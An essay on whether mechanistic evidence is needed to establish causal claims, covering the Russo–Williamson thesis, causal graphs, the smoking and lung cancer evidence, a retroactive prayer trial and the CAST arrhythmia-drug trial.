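# Is mechanistic evidence needed to confirm a causal claim? The debate, causal graphs, and claims about AI systems

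## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Causal claims, such as that a drug relieves pain or a pollutant causes cancer, often start from a correlation, meaning that two things occur together more often than expected by chance. Philosophers of science disagree about what else is needed to establish such a claim. Some think good enough statistics are sufficient, while others think researchers also need evidence of a mechanism that links the cause to the effect and explains how one produces the other. The dispute developed in the philosophy of medicine and has since spread to the social sciences. Anyone who studies an AI system faces the same choice, since they can gather statistics on its behavior and can sometimes also inspect its internal workings.

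Suppose that people who go through a job-training programme are more often in work afterwards than people who do not. This alone doesn't show that the programme got them their jobs. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), who use such a programme as a running example in *Causal Inference*, point out that better-educated or more motivated people may be more likely both to enrol and to find work, whether or not they enrol. Motivation would then be a confounder, a common cause of the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, lists twelve alternatives to causation as explanations for an observed correlation. Causation may run the other way. Researchers may have treated or measured the two groups differently, drawn too small a sample, or looked at so many outcomes that one of them was likely to match. Two quantities may simply both rise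 over time, as British bread prices and the sea level in Venice did, an example that Shan and Williamson (2021) take from the philosopher Elliott Sober in *Applying Evidential Pluralism to the social sciences*. Two variables may also be linked without either causing the other because they overlap in meaning or one is part of the other. To establish that training gets people into work, researchers have to rule out these alternative explanations, and the question is what kind of evidence can do that.

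### The Russo–Williamson thesis

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that causal claims in the health sciences rest on evidence of mechanisms as well as evidence of probabilistic dependence. In Williamson's 2019 wording of the thesis, establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires establishing that the cause and effect are "appropriately correlated" and that some mechanism explains instances of the effect in terms of the cause and can account for the correlation. Most of the words in this statement have a technical sense, and much of the controversy depends on them.

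Two variables A and B are appropriately correlated if they remain probabilistically dependent among people with the same values of C, the set of potential confounders, so that P(B | A, C) differs from P(B | C). The dependence has to hold in the population, not merely in the sample. Shan and Williamson (2023), in *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences*, add that "potential" confounders are those that might plausibly confound, given present evidence. This excludes some possible confounders, since nobody could foresee them all. A researcher may therefore adjust for every potential confounder and find a genuine correlation that is still due to a common cause no one had thought of. Evidence of a mechanism is supposed mainly to rule out this possibility.

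"Mechanism" covers two sorts of thing. The first consists of "entities and activities organized in such a way that they are responsible" for some phenomenon, such as the heart's way of pumping blood. *Who's afraid of mechanisms?* (Illari 2016) repeats this definition, which Illari and Williamson published in 2012. The second is a continuous process in space and time along which a signal travels, such as the electrical pulse that runs down a pacemaker's lead. Many real mechanisms combine the two, as in Williamson's example of the pacemaker, the lead and the heart together.

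To establish a claim is to support it well enough that one may use it as evidence when assessing other claims. Shan and Williamson require existing evidence to warrant high confidence both that the claim is true and that new evidence will not call it into question. This is a much higher bar than confirming a claim, which only means raising its probability. Establishing a claim also differs from acting on it as a precaution when the precaution is easy to take. Philosophers disagree about whether one can establish a false claim. Williamson thinks so, and gives the example that researchers had established stress as the principal cause of stomach ulcers until further work showed that it is not. Wilde (2025), in *Evidential Pluralism and accounts of establishing*, replies that some epistemologists admit only truths as evidence, and they would have to say that nobody had established the ulcer claim.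 Both sides can accept the thesis, though they will describe past failures such as the ulcer claim differently.

The word "normally" allows for two kinds of exception. The first is overdetermination, where the effect would have happened anyway, so the cause does not raise its probability. For example, an unstable atom may reach its ground state through either of two intermediate states, and whichever state it passes through causes the outcome without being correlated with it. The second is absence. If a failure to treat causes a blood clot, no mechanism can start from the treatment that nobody gave. Kincaid (2021), in *Mechanisms, good and bad*, objects that hedges of this sort are nearly uninformative, because no one has specified the population of cases in which the "usual" is supposed to hold. That objection is fair against "usually", but it has less force against Williamson's "normally",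 which marks out particular kinds of case rather than reporting a frequency.

### What one has to show, and by what kind of study

The thesis requires researchers to establish that a mechanism exists but not to know its details, a point that Williamson notes readers have sometimes misread. Finding the details is one way to show that the mechanism exists. Researchers must also establish that a correlation exists, but not how large it is.

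Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, addresses a related ambiguity. "Mechanistic evidence" can mean a type of evidence, such as laboratory work as opposed to a clinical trial, or it can mean evidence about a mechanism, whatever method produced it. Illari also asks which mechanism the evidence should concern and how much evidence is required. She finds that the thesis, as Russo and Williamson formulated it, is both true and false, because two weaker versions deserve support and the stronger ones do not.

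In later statements of the thesis, the two requirements concern the objects of evidence. Statistical evidence is then evidence that cause and effect vary together in a population, and mechanistic evidence is evidence that something links them, or of what the link is. One study may supply both. According to Shan and Williamson, if well-conducted trials find a large correlation, deal adequately with confounders, and rule out the other rival explanations, one might infer that some mechanism must be responsible. Whether a study counts as one of association or of mechanism also depends on the causal claim. A study of whether training improves skill is a study of association between the two, but it is a study of mechanism if the claim is about training and employment, because skill may be a step from training to employment. Much mechanistic evidence is therefore statistical in method.

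This reading makes the thesis easier to defend but also brings it closer to the view it opposes. If trials alone can show that a mechanism exists, a sceptic may well ask what requiring a mechanism adds. The standard counterexample raises the same doubt. Wilde reports that scientists seem to have established that smoking causes lung cancer on evidence that failed to establish a mechanism.

Evidential Pluralism is the general form of the thesis, no longer confined to medicine. In the 2023 statement by Shan and Williamson it has two components:

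- Object pluralism: to establish a causal claim one normally has to establish an appropriate correlation, and also a "mechanism complex" that involves the cause, is responsible for the effect, and can account for the extent of the correlation.
- Study pluralism: to assess a causal claim one normally has to assess the relevant association studies, which measure cause and effect together, and the relevant mechanistic studies, which look for features of the link, where such studies are available.

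The phrase "mechanism complex" allows for several mechanisms linking the same two variables, some of which may cancel others out. For example, a training course might teach people a trade but also keep them from looking for work while it lasts. Showing that the course teaches a trade would not show that it raises employment overall, which is why a mechanism without a correlation is not enough either. The reference to the extent of the correlation also makes the requirement stricter. Shan and Williamson reason that if a mechanism could produce only a small part of an observed correlation, something else must produce most of it and may well produce all of it. But it is hard to judge whether a mechanism could account for most of a correlation without knowing roughly how strongly it acts. The newer wording thus seems to require somewhat more than showing that a mechanism exists, though it still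 does not require the details.

### Three positions

On one view, statistical evidence is enough to confirm a causal claim. Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, describes a "black box stance", on which epidemiologists can and should draw causal conclusions without worrying about what mechanisms might lie beneath them. Evidence-based medicine, the movement that grades medical evidence by explicit rules, comes closest to this view in practice. Its hierarchies put randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives a treatment, and systematic reviews of such trials at or near the top. Shan and Williamson describe a teaching hierarchy from the State University of New York that places animal and test-tube research below editorials and opinions. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine puts "mechanism-based reasoning" on its lowest level, and GRADE, a very widely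 used system for rating evidence, admits no mechanistic studies. In practice, these rankings give little weight to evidence of mechanisms from outside clinical studies. But a ranking is not quite a theory of what evidence is enough, and Williamson allows that opinions within the movement differ over whether to ignore such evidence once clinical studies are available.

Russo and Williamson hold that confirming a causal claim requires both evidence of a correlation and evidence of a mechanism. Shan and Williamson describe the methods of the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which assesses whether substances and exposures cause cancer, as "arguably compatible" with this position.

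Kincaid holds that whether mechanistic evidence is needed depends on the case. It matters a lot when the causal hypothesis makes strong assumptions about the mechanism and has little other support, and we have strong evidence for or against those assumptions. It matters little when the hypothesis assumes hardly anything about the mechanism and already has good support, and we know little about the mechanism. Kincaid argues this for the social and behavioural sciences and leaves open whether the same is true of medicine. His main question is whether one can have good evidence for a causal claim without a mechanism, whereas Russo and Williamson ask what it takes to establish a causal claim. This is a higher standard, so someone could consistently agree with him about the first question and with them about the second.

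### Causal graphs

Kincaid makes his case with causal graphs, which are diagrams whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects and never form a loop. He draws one with six variables, which we can name using the job-training example.

In the causal graph, one arrow runs from training to skill and another from skill to work. Skill is a mediator, a variable on the way from cause to effect. Motivation is the confounder, with arrows to both training and work. Membership of a trade association is a collider, a variable that two others cause. Training and having a job both make membership more likely, so each has an arrow into it. The number of local vacancies is another cause of work and has a single arrow, which runs into work.

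A path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. Conditioning on a variable, also called "adjusting" or "controlling" for it, means comparing only cases that share a value of it. According to Wang and colleagues, conditioning on a mediator or a common cause blocks the path that runs through it. Conditioning on a collider, or on something it causes, opens a path that the collider otherwise blocks.

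To see why this matters, suppose that half of all job-seekers are motivated, and that 80 per cent of motivated people take the training but only 20 per cent of the rest do. Suppose also that the training has no effect, so 70 per cent of motivated people and 30 per cent of unmotivated people find work whether or not they take it. The table gives the share who find work.

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
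| Motivated | 70% | 70% |
| Not motivated | 30% | 30% |
| Everyone | 62% | 38% |

The bottom row has a gap of 24 points, all of it due to confounding, and conditioning on motivation correctly removes it. In a second case, the variable is skill instead of motivation. Half of all job-seekers train, 80 per cent of the trained acquire the skill against 20 per cent of the untrained, and 70 per cent of skilled people find work against 30 per cent of the unskilled. The table is the same except that its rows are labelled "skilled" and "not skilled". But here training does raise employment by 24 points, so conditioning on skill wrongly removes the gap.

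However much data we had on these three variables alone, we could not tell the two stories apart, because their graphs imply the same dependencies. We also need to know something the data don't include, in this case that motivation comes before the training and skill comes after it. Here Kincaid gives some ground to his opponents. He says that a researcher who adjusts for other variables need not know what the mechanism is, but does need to know that those variables are not part of it and are not common effects of the cause and the outcome.

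Conditioning on a collider produces the opposite error. Suppose that training has no effect on work, that half of all job-seekers train, and that half of the trained and half of the untrained find jobs. The association admits anyone who has trained or has a job, so all of its untrained members have jobs, but only half of its trained members do. Within the association, training therefore appears to halve a person's chance of work. Kincaid adds that conditioning on a cause of a collider leads to a similar error. This looks like a mistake, because under the rule in Wang and colleagues the error comes from conditioning on the collider's effects.

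An intervention is different from conditioning. To intervene on training is to set it from outside, by a lottery for instance, so that motivation no longer has any influence on who trains. In the graph one deletes every arrow into training and leaves the rest alone. The notation is do(training), due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. With t for training, m for motivation and w for work, the two quantities are:

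P(w | t) = Σ P(m | t) · P(w | t, m), summing over the values of m

P(w | do(t)) = Σ P(m) · P(w | t, m), summing over the values of m

The two quantities differ only in how they weight the rows of the table. The observational quantity weights each row by how common motivation is among people who chose that option, and the do-quantity weights it by how common motivation is among everybody. With the figures above, the do-quantity is 50 per cent with training and 50 per cent without, so the effect is zero. In the version with skill, no arrow runs into training, so there is none to delete and the gap of 24 points remains.

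### Where a mechanism sits in a graph

A mechanism may lie in the function behind an arrow. In the equations that accompany such a graph, each variable is a function of its direct causes and of unmeasured background factors. The equation for work might be w = f(m, t, ε), where ε stands for the background factors. The graph shows that there is an arrow but does not specify f. Wang and colleagues describe each equation as a self-contained causal mechanism that stays the same when somebody intervenes on other variables. They also warn that this can fail, for instance when giving people a treatment changes how they report their outcomes.

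A mechanism may also appear as a variable between cause and effect, as skill does. Kincaid calls this a horizontal mechanism because it lies at the same level as the things it connects. The difference from the previous case depends partly on how much detail the graph includes. If the graph omits skill and has an arrow straight from training to work, the same mechanism is inside the function.

Kincaid's vertical mechanisms are the parts of a thing, and the structure of those parts, that explain what it does, as the molecules of a gas explain its pressure. These do not fit into a causal graph alongside the wholes they compose. The do-operation requires that each variable can be set separately, but a town's unemployment rate is made up of its residents' employment, so nobody can change the rate while leaving every resident's employment as it was. Regression has a similar problem because it estimates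 what happens when one variable changes and the others stay the same. Kincaid concludes that including evidence about parts can cause errors in these standard methods, not that such evidence is worthless.

Williamson has a more general objection to inferring mechanisms from graphs. He argues that a mechanism is typically more than a network of causes, because its organisation also matters: where the parts are, in what order they act, and how one level is built out of another. His extreme example is a chimney, which draws smoke out of a house purely because of how its bricks are arranged, not through any activity among them. One could add a variable for the shape of the flue and draw an arrow from it to the flow of smoke, but the graph would then show that the arrangement makes a difference without showing how.

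The objection also limits what Kincaid's examples can prove against Russo and Williamson. He takes them to claim that intervening variables are essential, and then shows how adjusting for an intervening variable can hide a real effect. But their thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, which doesn't require holding that mechanism fixed in a regression. A researcher who found that training improves skill, and that skill gets people hired, could use both findings without adjusting for skill.

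## Smoking and lung cancer, a cause accepted before its mechanism was known

Critics of the Russo–Williamson thesis often appeal to smoking. By the early 1960s medical authorities had concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer, largely by counting who smoked and who fell ill. Biochemists did not trace a route from a chemical in smoke to particular mutations in lung tumours until the 1990s. If the earlier researchers had already established that smoking causes lung cancer, it seems that researchers can establish a causal claim without establishing a mechanism.

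### The evidence from 1950 to 1996

*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported a case-control study, which compares the past of people who have a disease with that of people who don't. Doll and Hill questioned 649 men with lung cancer and 649 men of similar ages with other illnesses. Two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Nearly all the men in both groups smoked, so the percentages of smokers barely differ, but there were about 323 smokers for every non-smoker among the men with lung cancer and only about 23 among the others. The first ratio is about 14 times the second, and because lung cancer is rare, a smoker's risk of it is roughly 14 times a non-smoker's.

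Such a study relies on what sick people remember. A cohort study avoids this by recording people's habits first and then waiting to see who falls ill. In 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to Britain's doctors, and about 40,000 replied. Their 1956 report, *Lung Cancer and Other Causes of Death in Relation to Smoking*, gave these death rates among the men, where a gram of tobacco is roughly one cigarette:

| Tobacco per day | Lung cancer deaths per 1,000 men per year |
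|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| 1–14 grams | 0.47 |
| 15–24 grams | 0.86 |
| 25 grams or more | 1.66 |

The heaviest smokers died of lung cancer about 24 times as often as the non-smokers.

The Royal College of Physicians reviewed the evidence in 1962. According to *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis* (Wilde, 2024), the College considered whether a common cause might explain both smoking and cancer, but concluded that the hypothesis that smoking is "a cause, in the ordinary sense, of lung cancer" fitted all the evidence better. It also suggested educational campaigns and restrictions on smoking in public places.

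Doll and Peto (1976), in *Mortality in Relation to Smoking*, reported on twenty years of the doctors' study. Each year lung cancer killed 140 of every 100,000 men who smoked only cigarettes, and 10 of every 100,000 non-smokers. Many of the doctors gave up smoking during those years, and lung cancer became relatively less common in the group, while other cancers did not. This is hard to explain if a gene causes both the habit and the disease, because the doctors' genes did not change when they stopped smoking.

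Researchers did have some evidence about mechanisms in this period. In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Croninger produced cancers in mice by painting their skin with tar condensed from cigarette smoke, though results from mouse skin may not apply to human lungs. Much more specific evidence came in 1996, when Denissenko, Pao and colleagues published *Preferential Formation of Benzo[a]pyrene Adducts at Lung Cancer Mutational Hotspots in P53*. Cigarette smoke contains benzo[a]pyrene, which the body converts into a compound that binds to DNA. Denissenko's team treated human cells with this compound and mapped where it bound to P53, a gene that normally suppresses tumours. It bound most strongly at three positions where human lung cancers most often have mutations.

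### How strong a confounder would have to be

In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic trait might make people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to lung cancer. Researchers could not adjust for an unidentified gene, but Cornfield and colleagues (1959) showed in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* that they could still calculate how strong such a factor must be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

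Suppose that smoking has no effect at all, and that some factor U multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by k. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have U and p₀ the share of non-smokers who have it. If we count the risk of a person without U as 1, the average risk is 1 + p₁(k − 1) among smokers and 1 + p₀(k − 1) among non-smokers. The ratio R that a study would observe is the first divided by the second:

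R = [1 + p₁(k − 1)] / [1 + p₀(k − 1)]

Solving for p₁ gives:

p₁ = R · p₀ + (R − 1) / (k − 1)

The last term is positive, so p₁ must be more than R times p₀. To produce the ninefold difference in risk that Cornfield and colleagues used, U must be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Since p₁ cannot exceed 100 per cent, k must be at least R, so U must multiply the risk at least ninefold.

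In practice, U would have to far exceed these minimums. If 5 per cent of non-smokers have U and it multiplies the risk by 21, then 85 per cent of smokers must have it to produce the ninefold difference. If 10 per cent of non-smokers have U, it must multiply the risk by 81 even if every smoker has it. If more than one in nine non-smokers have U, it cannot produce the ninefold difference, however much it raises the risk. For the 24-fold difference between heavy smokers and non-smokers, this limit is about 4 per cent of non-smokers.

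The calculation rules out weak confounders but not a very strong one. Such a confounder would have to be closely tied to smoking and more common among heavier smokers, and its effect would have to fade when people quit. Dismissing it means judging that so powerful a factor would have been found. That judgement requires background knowledge, but not knowledge of how smoke might produce a tumour.

### Two arguments for requiring a mechanism

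The first argument for the thesis is that a correlation can have many non-causal explanations, and evidence of a mechanism helps to exclude them, for instance by showing which way the causation runs or which variables could be confounders. But as Wilde points out, this argument shows only that a correlation is not enough. It gives little reason to think that the additional evidence must establish a mechanism. Cornfield's calculation, for example, excluded an alternative explanation without evidence of a mechanism.

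The second argument concerns the purpose of causal claims in medicine. Doctors use them to predict the results of interventions, such as persuading people to stop smoking, and these predictions require the cause to make a difference to the effect. Doctors also use causal claims to explain, as when they attribute a patient's cancer to forty years of cigarettes. Russo and Williamson hold that such an explanation works by pointing to a mechanism that actually exists. If so, "smoking causes lung cancer" implies that some mechanism links the two. Wilde adds a premise the argument needs, that researchers have established a claim only if they have also established what it logically implies. It follows that they have established a causal claim only if they have also established that a mechanism exists.

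This further premise is easy to defend if establishing a claim means making it highly probable. A claim cannot be more probable than something it implies. So if the causal claim implies a mechanism, evidence cannot make it 99 per cent probable that smoking causes lung cancer but only 80 per cent probable that a mechanism links them.

However, this leaves open which of the two claims researchers must support first. They may become confident that a mechanism exists because they are already confident of the cause. This is roughly Broadbent's position in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*. He accepts that anyone who makes a general causal claim asserts that a mechanism exists, and he thinks finding the mechanism is a good goal for research, but he denies that researchers must find it before they are entitled to the causal claim. One of his examples is raki, a clear Turkish spirit that turns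 cloudy when mixed with water. He thinks it would be absurd to say that the Turks did not know that adding water caused the cloudiness until somebody worked out the mechanism.

### How far the counterexamples reach

The philosopher Jeremy Howick has collected medical examples of the same kind. Williamson and Wilde report several: aspirin for pain, general anaesthesia, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and soot as a cause of scrotal cancer, which doctors recognised long before they knew about benzo[a]pyrene. Most of these examples, like the raki, show that one can establish a cause without knowing how it works. This is consistent with the thesis, which doesn't require knowing the details of the mechanism. To refute the thesis, a critic needs a case in which researchers established the cause while the existence of any mechanism was still in doubt.

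Both sides of the debate cite the case of childbed fever. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis found that deaths from this infection fell on a Vienna maternity ward when medical students disinfected their hands. Many of his colleagues rejected his explanation. Russo and Williamson cite this in support of their thesis, because acceptance came only with the germ theory of disease. Broadbent replies that the colleagues were wrong to wait. Semmelweis proposed a mechanism, in which decaying organic matter entered the blood, but we now reject it, so it cannot be our reason for thinking he was right about disinfection. Broadbent also asks what we ought to believe if germ theory had never been developed. The thesis seems to imply that we should still doubt Semmelweis, however many further trials of disinfection had succeeded. Its defenders can avoid this implication only by saying that enough successful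 trials would themselves show that a mechanism exists.

A defender might instead deny that anyone had established before 1976 that smoking causes lung cancer, perhaps because a genetic predisposition was still possible. Wilde disagrees. He argues that the 1962 report's proposals would have been inappropriate as mere precautions, because misguided measures waste money and damage public trust. I'd put less weight on this argument than on the studies themselves, since precautions against a deadly disease can be reasonable well before anybody has established its cause. The evidence from doctors who had given up smoking makes it much harder to maintain that the question was still open.

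### What is left of the thesis if population studies can suffice

Williamson has a reply to the childbed fever case. He grants that clinical studies, his term for studies that measure the supposed cause and effect in people, can sometimes establish a causal claim by themselves, but he says that they then also establish that a mechanism exists. Suppose that enough good, independent studies agree on a large correlation, that researchers have ruled out every non-causal explanation of it, and that there is no evidence against a mechanism. Williamson argues that one variable must then cause the other, and that some mechanism must link them whichever way the causation runs. If the timing rules out the supposed effect causing the supposed cause, the causal claim is established.

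The smoking evidence fits this pattern well. The correlation was very large, studies of different designs agreed, and the cohort study recorded smoking before the deaths. Cornfield's calculation ruled out all but the most extreme confounders. Wilde objects that such studies give very little evidence about the details of a mechanism, and so may make its existence plausible without establishing it. But one can be sure that a mechanism exists while knowing almost nothing about it. If the studies excluded every non-causal explanation, they showed that there was a mechanism, and if they did not, they also failed to establish the cause.

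This reply works too easily, because it lets the same population data satisfy both of Williamson's requirements. Stegenga's *Evidence of effectiveness* contrasts the view that only population-level data should support a claim that an intervention works with the view that mechanistic evidence must support it too. Williamson's reply brings the second view very close to the first. In his account, researchers infer a mechanism only after they have eliminated everything except causation in one direction or the other. The mechanism is then a consequence of the causal claim and adds no support for it.

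Williamson gives two reasons for denying that his thesis has become trivial. The first is that his conditions are seldom met. He had trouble finding examples in the reviews of the International Agency for Research on Cancer, and suggests mists from strong inorganic acids as one rare possibility. In most cases, then, researchers need evidence about mechanisms from another source.

His other reason is that the thesis still conflicts with evidence-based medicine as practised. Some newborn babies have lungs too immature to oxygenate their blood, and doctors can use a machine to oxygenate it outside the body. Observational studies suggested that this raised survival from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent, and doctors understood well how the machine worked. Researchers nevertheless carried out at least five randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson agrees with the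 philosopher John Worrall that these trials were unnecessary, because the large effect and the known mechanism had together already established that the treatment worked. Under the thesis, strong evidence that no mechanism exists can also block a causal inference from a good trial, as with a trial of prayers said years after the patients had left hospital.

These are real disagreements with a movement that ranks randomised trials above everything else. But the example of the babies shows that mechanistic evidence can make up for weaker statistics, not that researchers always need it. The smoking case is about whether they do. Broadbent thinks population studies can be enough. Williamson's version requires only that researchers exclude the non-causal explanations and have no good evidence that a mechanism is impossible. Broadbent could easily accept the first condition, and probably the second.

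### Gillies's weaker thesis and Wilde's dilemma

The philosopher Donald Gillies responds to the smoking case by weakening the thesis. Wilde reports his view that researchers must establish a correlation but that the mechanism need only be plausible, meaning that general background knowledge confirms it even if nobody has tested it by experiment. This requirement rules out merely persuasive stories, which, as critics have pointed out, one can nearly always invent in the social sciences. In 1976 people knew that cigarette smoke contains many chemicals, that some were likely to reach the lungs, and that certain chemicals can start tumours. Gillies concludes that Doll and Peto had established the causal claim when the mechanism was plausible but not confirmed by experiment.

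According to Wilde, defenders of the thesis now face a dilemma. If they keep the strong version, they have to deny a very plausible counterexample. If they weaken it, they have to give up the second argument for it, that causal claims explain because they imply mechanisms. That argument implies that anyone who has established a cause has established a mechanism, which the weak version denies. And if a causal claim can explain without implying a mechanism, it is unclear why even a plausible mechanism should be necessary.

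Wilde's solution draws on a debate about knowledge. Some philosophers hold that if you know something, your evidence must entail it. One objection is that people seem to know that all emeralds are green after examining only some of them. One reply is that the evidence you start from need not entail the conclusion, but once you know the conclusion, it becomes part of your evidence, which then entails it. Wilde treats causal claims the same way. To establish that smoking causes lung cancer, researchers need only evidence that makes a mechanism plausible. Once they have established the causal claim, they have thereby established that a mechanism exists. Gillies's weak thesis thus describes what researchers need in order to establish a causal claim, and the strong thesis describes what follows once they have established it.

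This is consistent, and it explains the smoking case well. It also concedes most of what Broadbent wanted, since researchers can no longer use the strong thesis to decide what evidence to collect. They can use only the weak thesis for that, and medical researchers can very often supply the evidence it requires.

The dilemma may depend on an ambiguity in "plausible". If Gillies means plausible on all the evidence, including the population studies, he cannot also hold that the causal claim is nearly certain and implies a mechanism, for the reason about probabilities given above. But his definition mentions only background knowledge. The existence of a mechanism could be merely plausible given that knowledge and become nearly certain when the doctors' death rates are added. On this reading, a defender can accept Gillies's description of 1976 and still hold that anyone who has established a cause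 has also established a mechanism.

### The 2025 exchange over "establishing"

Wilde's own solution depends on what counts as establishing a claim, a question he returned to in 2025. Shan and Williamson had required that a researcher's prior evidence warrant high and stable confidence in the claim. Wilde prefers to say only that an established claim is one that may be used as evidence, and to leave open what qualifies it for that use. He thinks this would put fewer people off Evidential Pluralism. As one possible account of what qualifies a claim, he suggests a knowledge theory, on which a claim is established when it follows from what somebody knows.

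Shan and Williamson had already objected in their 2023 book that the knowledge theory makes establishing infallible and implies that people cannot always determine what their evidence is. They thought that both consequences departed from how scientists use the words "establish" and "evidence". Wilde replies to the first objection that the theory makes establishing infallible only relative to a person's total evidence, which includes the newly established claim. The earlier evidence doesn't have to have ruled out every possibility of error. He replies to the second that their own account probably has the same problem, because a researcher may be unable to know whether the evidence warrants enough confidence.

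For smoking, Shan and Williamson must say that the available evidence had to support the existence of a mechanism to the full standard before anyone could conclude that smoking causes cancer, while Wilde can say that the existence of a mechanism became established along with the cause. But if the causal claim implies that a mechanism exists, evidence that warranted high confidence in the claim already warranted at least as much confidence in the mechanism's existence. The remaining question is whether that confidence was stable, and it is hard to see how later findings could have shaken it without also shaking confidence that smoking causes cancer. The disagreement matters for the theory of evidence, but it changes little about what anyone should have concluded from the studies of smoking.

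### Two regresses

Kincaid has a more general objection. If every causal claim needs a mechanism, and the mechanism linking smoking to cancer is damage to DNA, then "smoking damages DNA" and "damage to DNA causes cancer" are causal claims that need mechanisms too, and so on without end. Broadbent similarly argues that the search either reaches causal relations with no mechanism beneath them or never finishes. Either way, no one would obtain the evidence that the requirement calls for.

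This regress shows that researchers cannot be required to identify a mechanism for every causal claim. It does not refute Williamson's version, because his elimination argument can establish that a mechanism exists for any link that has been studied well enough, without anyone having to examine how that link works. But this defence relies on the concession that brought his thesis close to its rival. Gillies's version can end the regress sooner, at whatever background knowledge already makes plausible. And if the existence of a mechanism is only a consequence of the causal claim, as in Wilde's strong thesis, researchers do not have to collect evidence for an endless series of mechanisms first. Defenders can also point out that the original thesis covers only medicine, which leaves open whether the most basic causes in physics have mechanisms.

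Kincaid's second regress concerns the evidence itself. Russo and Williamson wrote in 2007 as if probabilities and mechanisms were two separate elements of evidence. But researchers learn about mechanisms from experiments, which compare what happens with and without an intervention, and that comparison is also a correlation. If correlations always need support from mechanistic evidence, and mechanistic evidence consists of further correlations, then those correlations need support too, and the regress never ends.

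This counts against the view that mechanistic evidence is a special type of evidence, independent of correlations. It has much less force if we follow Illari in separating the type of evidence from what it is evidence about. A correlation between benzo[a]pyrene and damage to P53 is evidence about a step between smoking and cancer, and it can support the causal claim without being a different type of evidence from other correlations. Kincaid accepts that such steps can help. If someone finds that a mediator correlates with both the cause and the effect, a critic who blames a confounder must explain those correlations too.

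The molecular findings count against the idea that a gene made people both smoke and develop tumours. Such a gene might have accounted for the death rates if its effects were strong enough to meet Cornfield's conditions, but it would give no reason to expect the mutations in lung cancers to fall where a chemical from cigarette smoke binds to DNA.

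## Retroactive prayer and heart drugs, where trials and mechanisms disagree

The molecular findings about smoking agreed with the population studies. In two other cases, a randomised trial conflicted with what people knew, or thought they knew, about mechanisms. People who want evidence of mechanisms cite a trial in which patients seemed to benefit from prayers said years after they had left hospital. People who distrust such evidence cite a trial in which drugs that were expected to save lives after a heart attack increased deaths.

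### Prayers for patients who had already left hospital

Leibovici (2001), in *Effects of remote, retroactive intercessory prayer on outcomes*, used the records of all 3,393 adults found to have a bloodstream infection at one hospital between 1990 and 1996. In July 2000, at least four years after the patients had gone home or died, he divided them at random into two groups. According to *Prayer and healing* (Andrade and Radhakrishnan, 2009), someone received a list of the first names in one group and said a short prayer for the whole group's recovery.

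| | Prayer group | Control group | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 28.1% | 30.2% | 0.4 |
| Median stay | 7 days | 8 days | 0.01 |
| Upper quartile of stay | 13 days | 16 days | |
| Longest stay | 165 days | 320 days | |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the prayer did nothing. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. Fever was also significantly shorter in the prayer group (P = 0.04). Leibovici concluded that doctors should consider using such prayer in clinical practice.

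Chance is a better explanation for the result than a few very long stays. With three outcomes, each tested at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false positive can be as high as 15 per cent. Andrade and Radhakrishnan point out that Leibovici could easily have randomised the same records again to see whether the result held up. They also object that the medians barely differ and that the result depended on a few very long stays, but Leibovici reported a gap of three days at the upper quartile as well, which a handful of extreme cases would not produce.

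Most of the usual biases cannot explain the result. Doctors could not have treated the prayer group differently, because treatment had ended before patients were assigned to groups. The trial was quite good, judged by its design alone.

Starr, Frawley and colleagues (2004) repeated the experiment in *Effect of Remote, retroactive intercessory prayer on outcome in trauma patients*, with 33,473 patients admitted to a trauma centre since 1996. The median stay was 2 days in both groups, and 4.6 per cent of each group died. The study had a 99 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point in mortality. Further statistical evidence thus corrected the earlier result, though hardly anyone had waited for it before rejecting the effect.

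Leibovici's paper appeared in the Christmas issue of the *BMJ*, which traditionally carries light-hearted articles. According to *Divine intervention?* (Jørgensen, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009), he later called it a "non-study", because no result could change a probability that was so low beforehand. Yet a review of prayer trials by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, included it without mentioning that the prayers came years too late. Leibovici's study carried 75 per cent of the weight in the analysis of deaths and led to a statistically significant benefit. Reviewers who judge a trial by its design alone can evidently mistake such a study for real evidence.

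However, we can rule out the effect because we know that causes do not come after their effects, not because we have studied some mechanism in detail. A few writers proposed mechanisms from quantum theory, but Jørgensen and colleagues dismiss these as a misunderstanding of the physics. Someone who thinks epidemiologists can ignore mechanisms could still reject the prayer trial on timing alone. The case shows that interpreting trial results requires background knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that it requires mechanistic knowledge in particular.

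### Drugs that suppressed the warning sign and raised the death rate

A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and leaves it prone to extra beats, in which a chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (2021) quotes Howick's explanation that extra beats can degenerate into fibrillation, an uncoordinated quivering that stops the heart from pumping. Some drugs suppress extra beats, so doctors reasoned that these drugs should prevent deaths.

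The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this reasoning in the late 1980s. Its investigators randomised only patients whose extra beats had been suppressed by a drug in an initial check, so they had direct evidence for the first step of the mechanism in the people they were studying. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, gives the final figures for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent), or about five extra deaths for every hundred patients treated. The investigators had stopped this part of the trial early. The largest increase was in deaths from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were meant to prevent, with 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

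The reasoning had two gaps. Extra beats might be partly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would not repair the damage. The drugs might also affect the heart through some other path. A patient's survival depends on the combined effect of all the paths, and evidence that a drug suppresses extra beats covers only one step on one of them.

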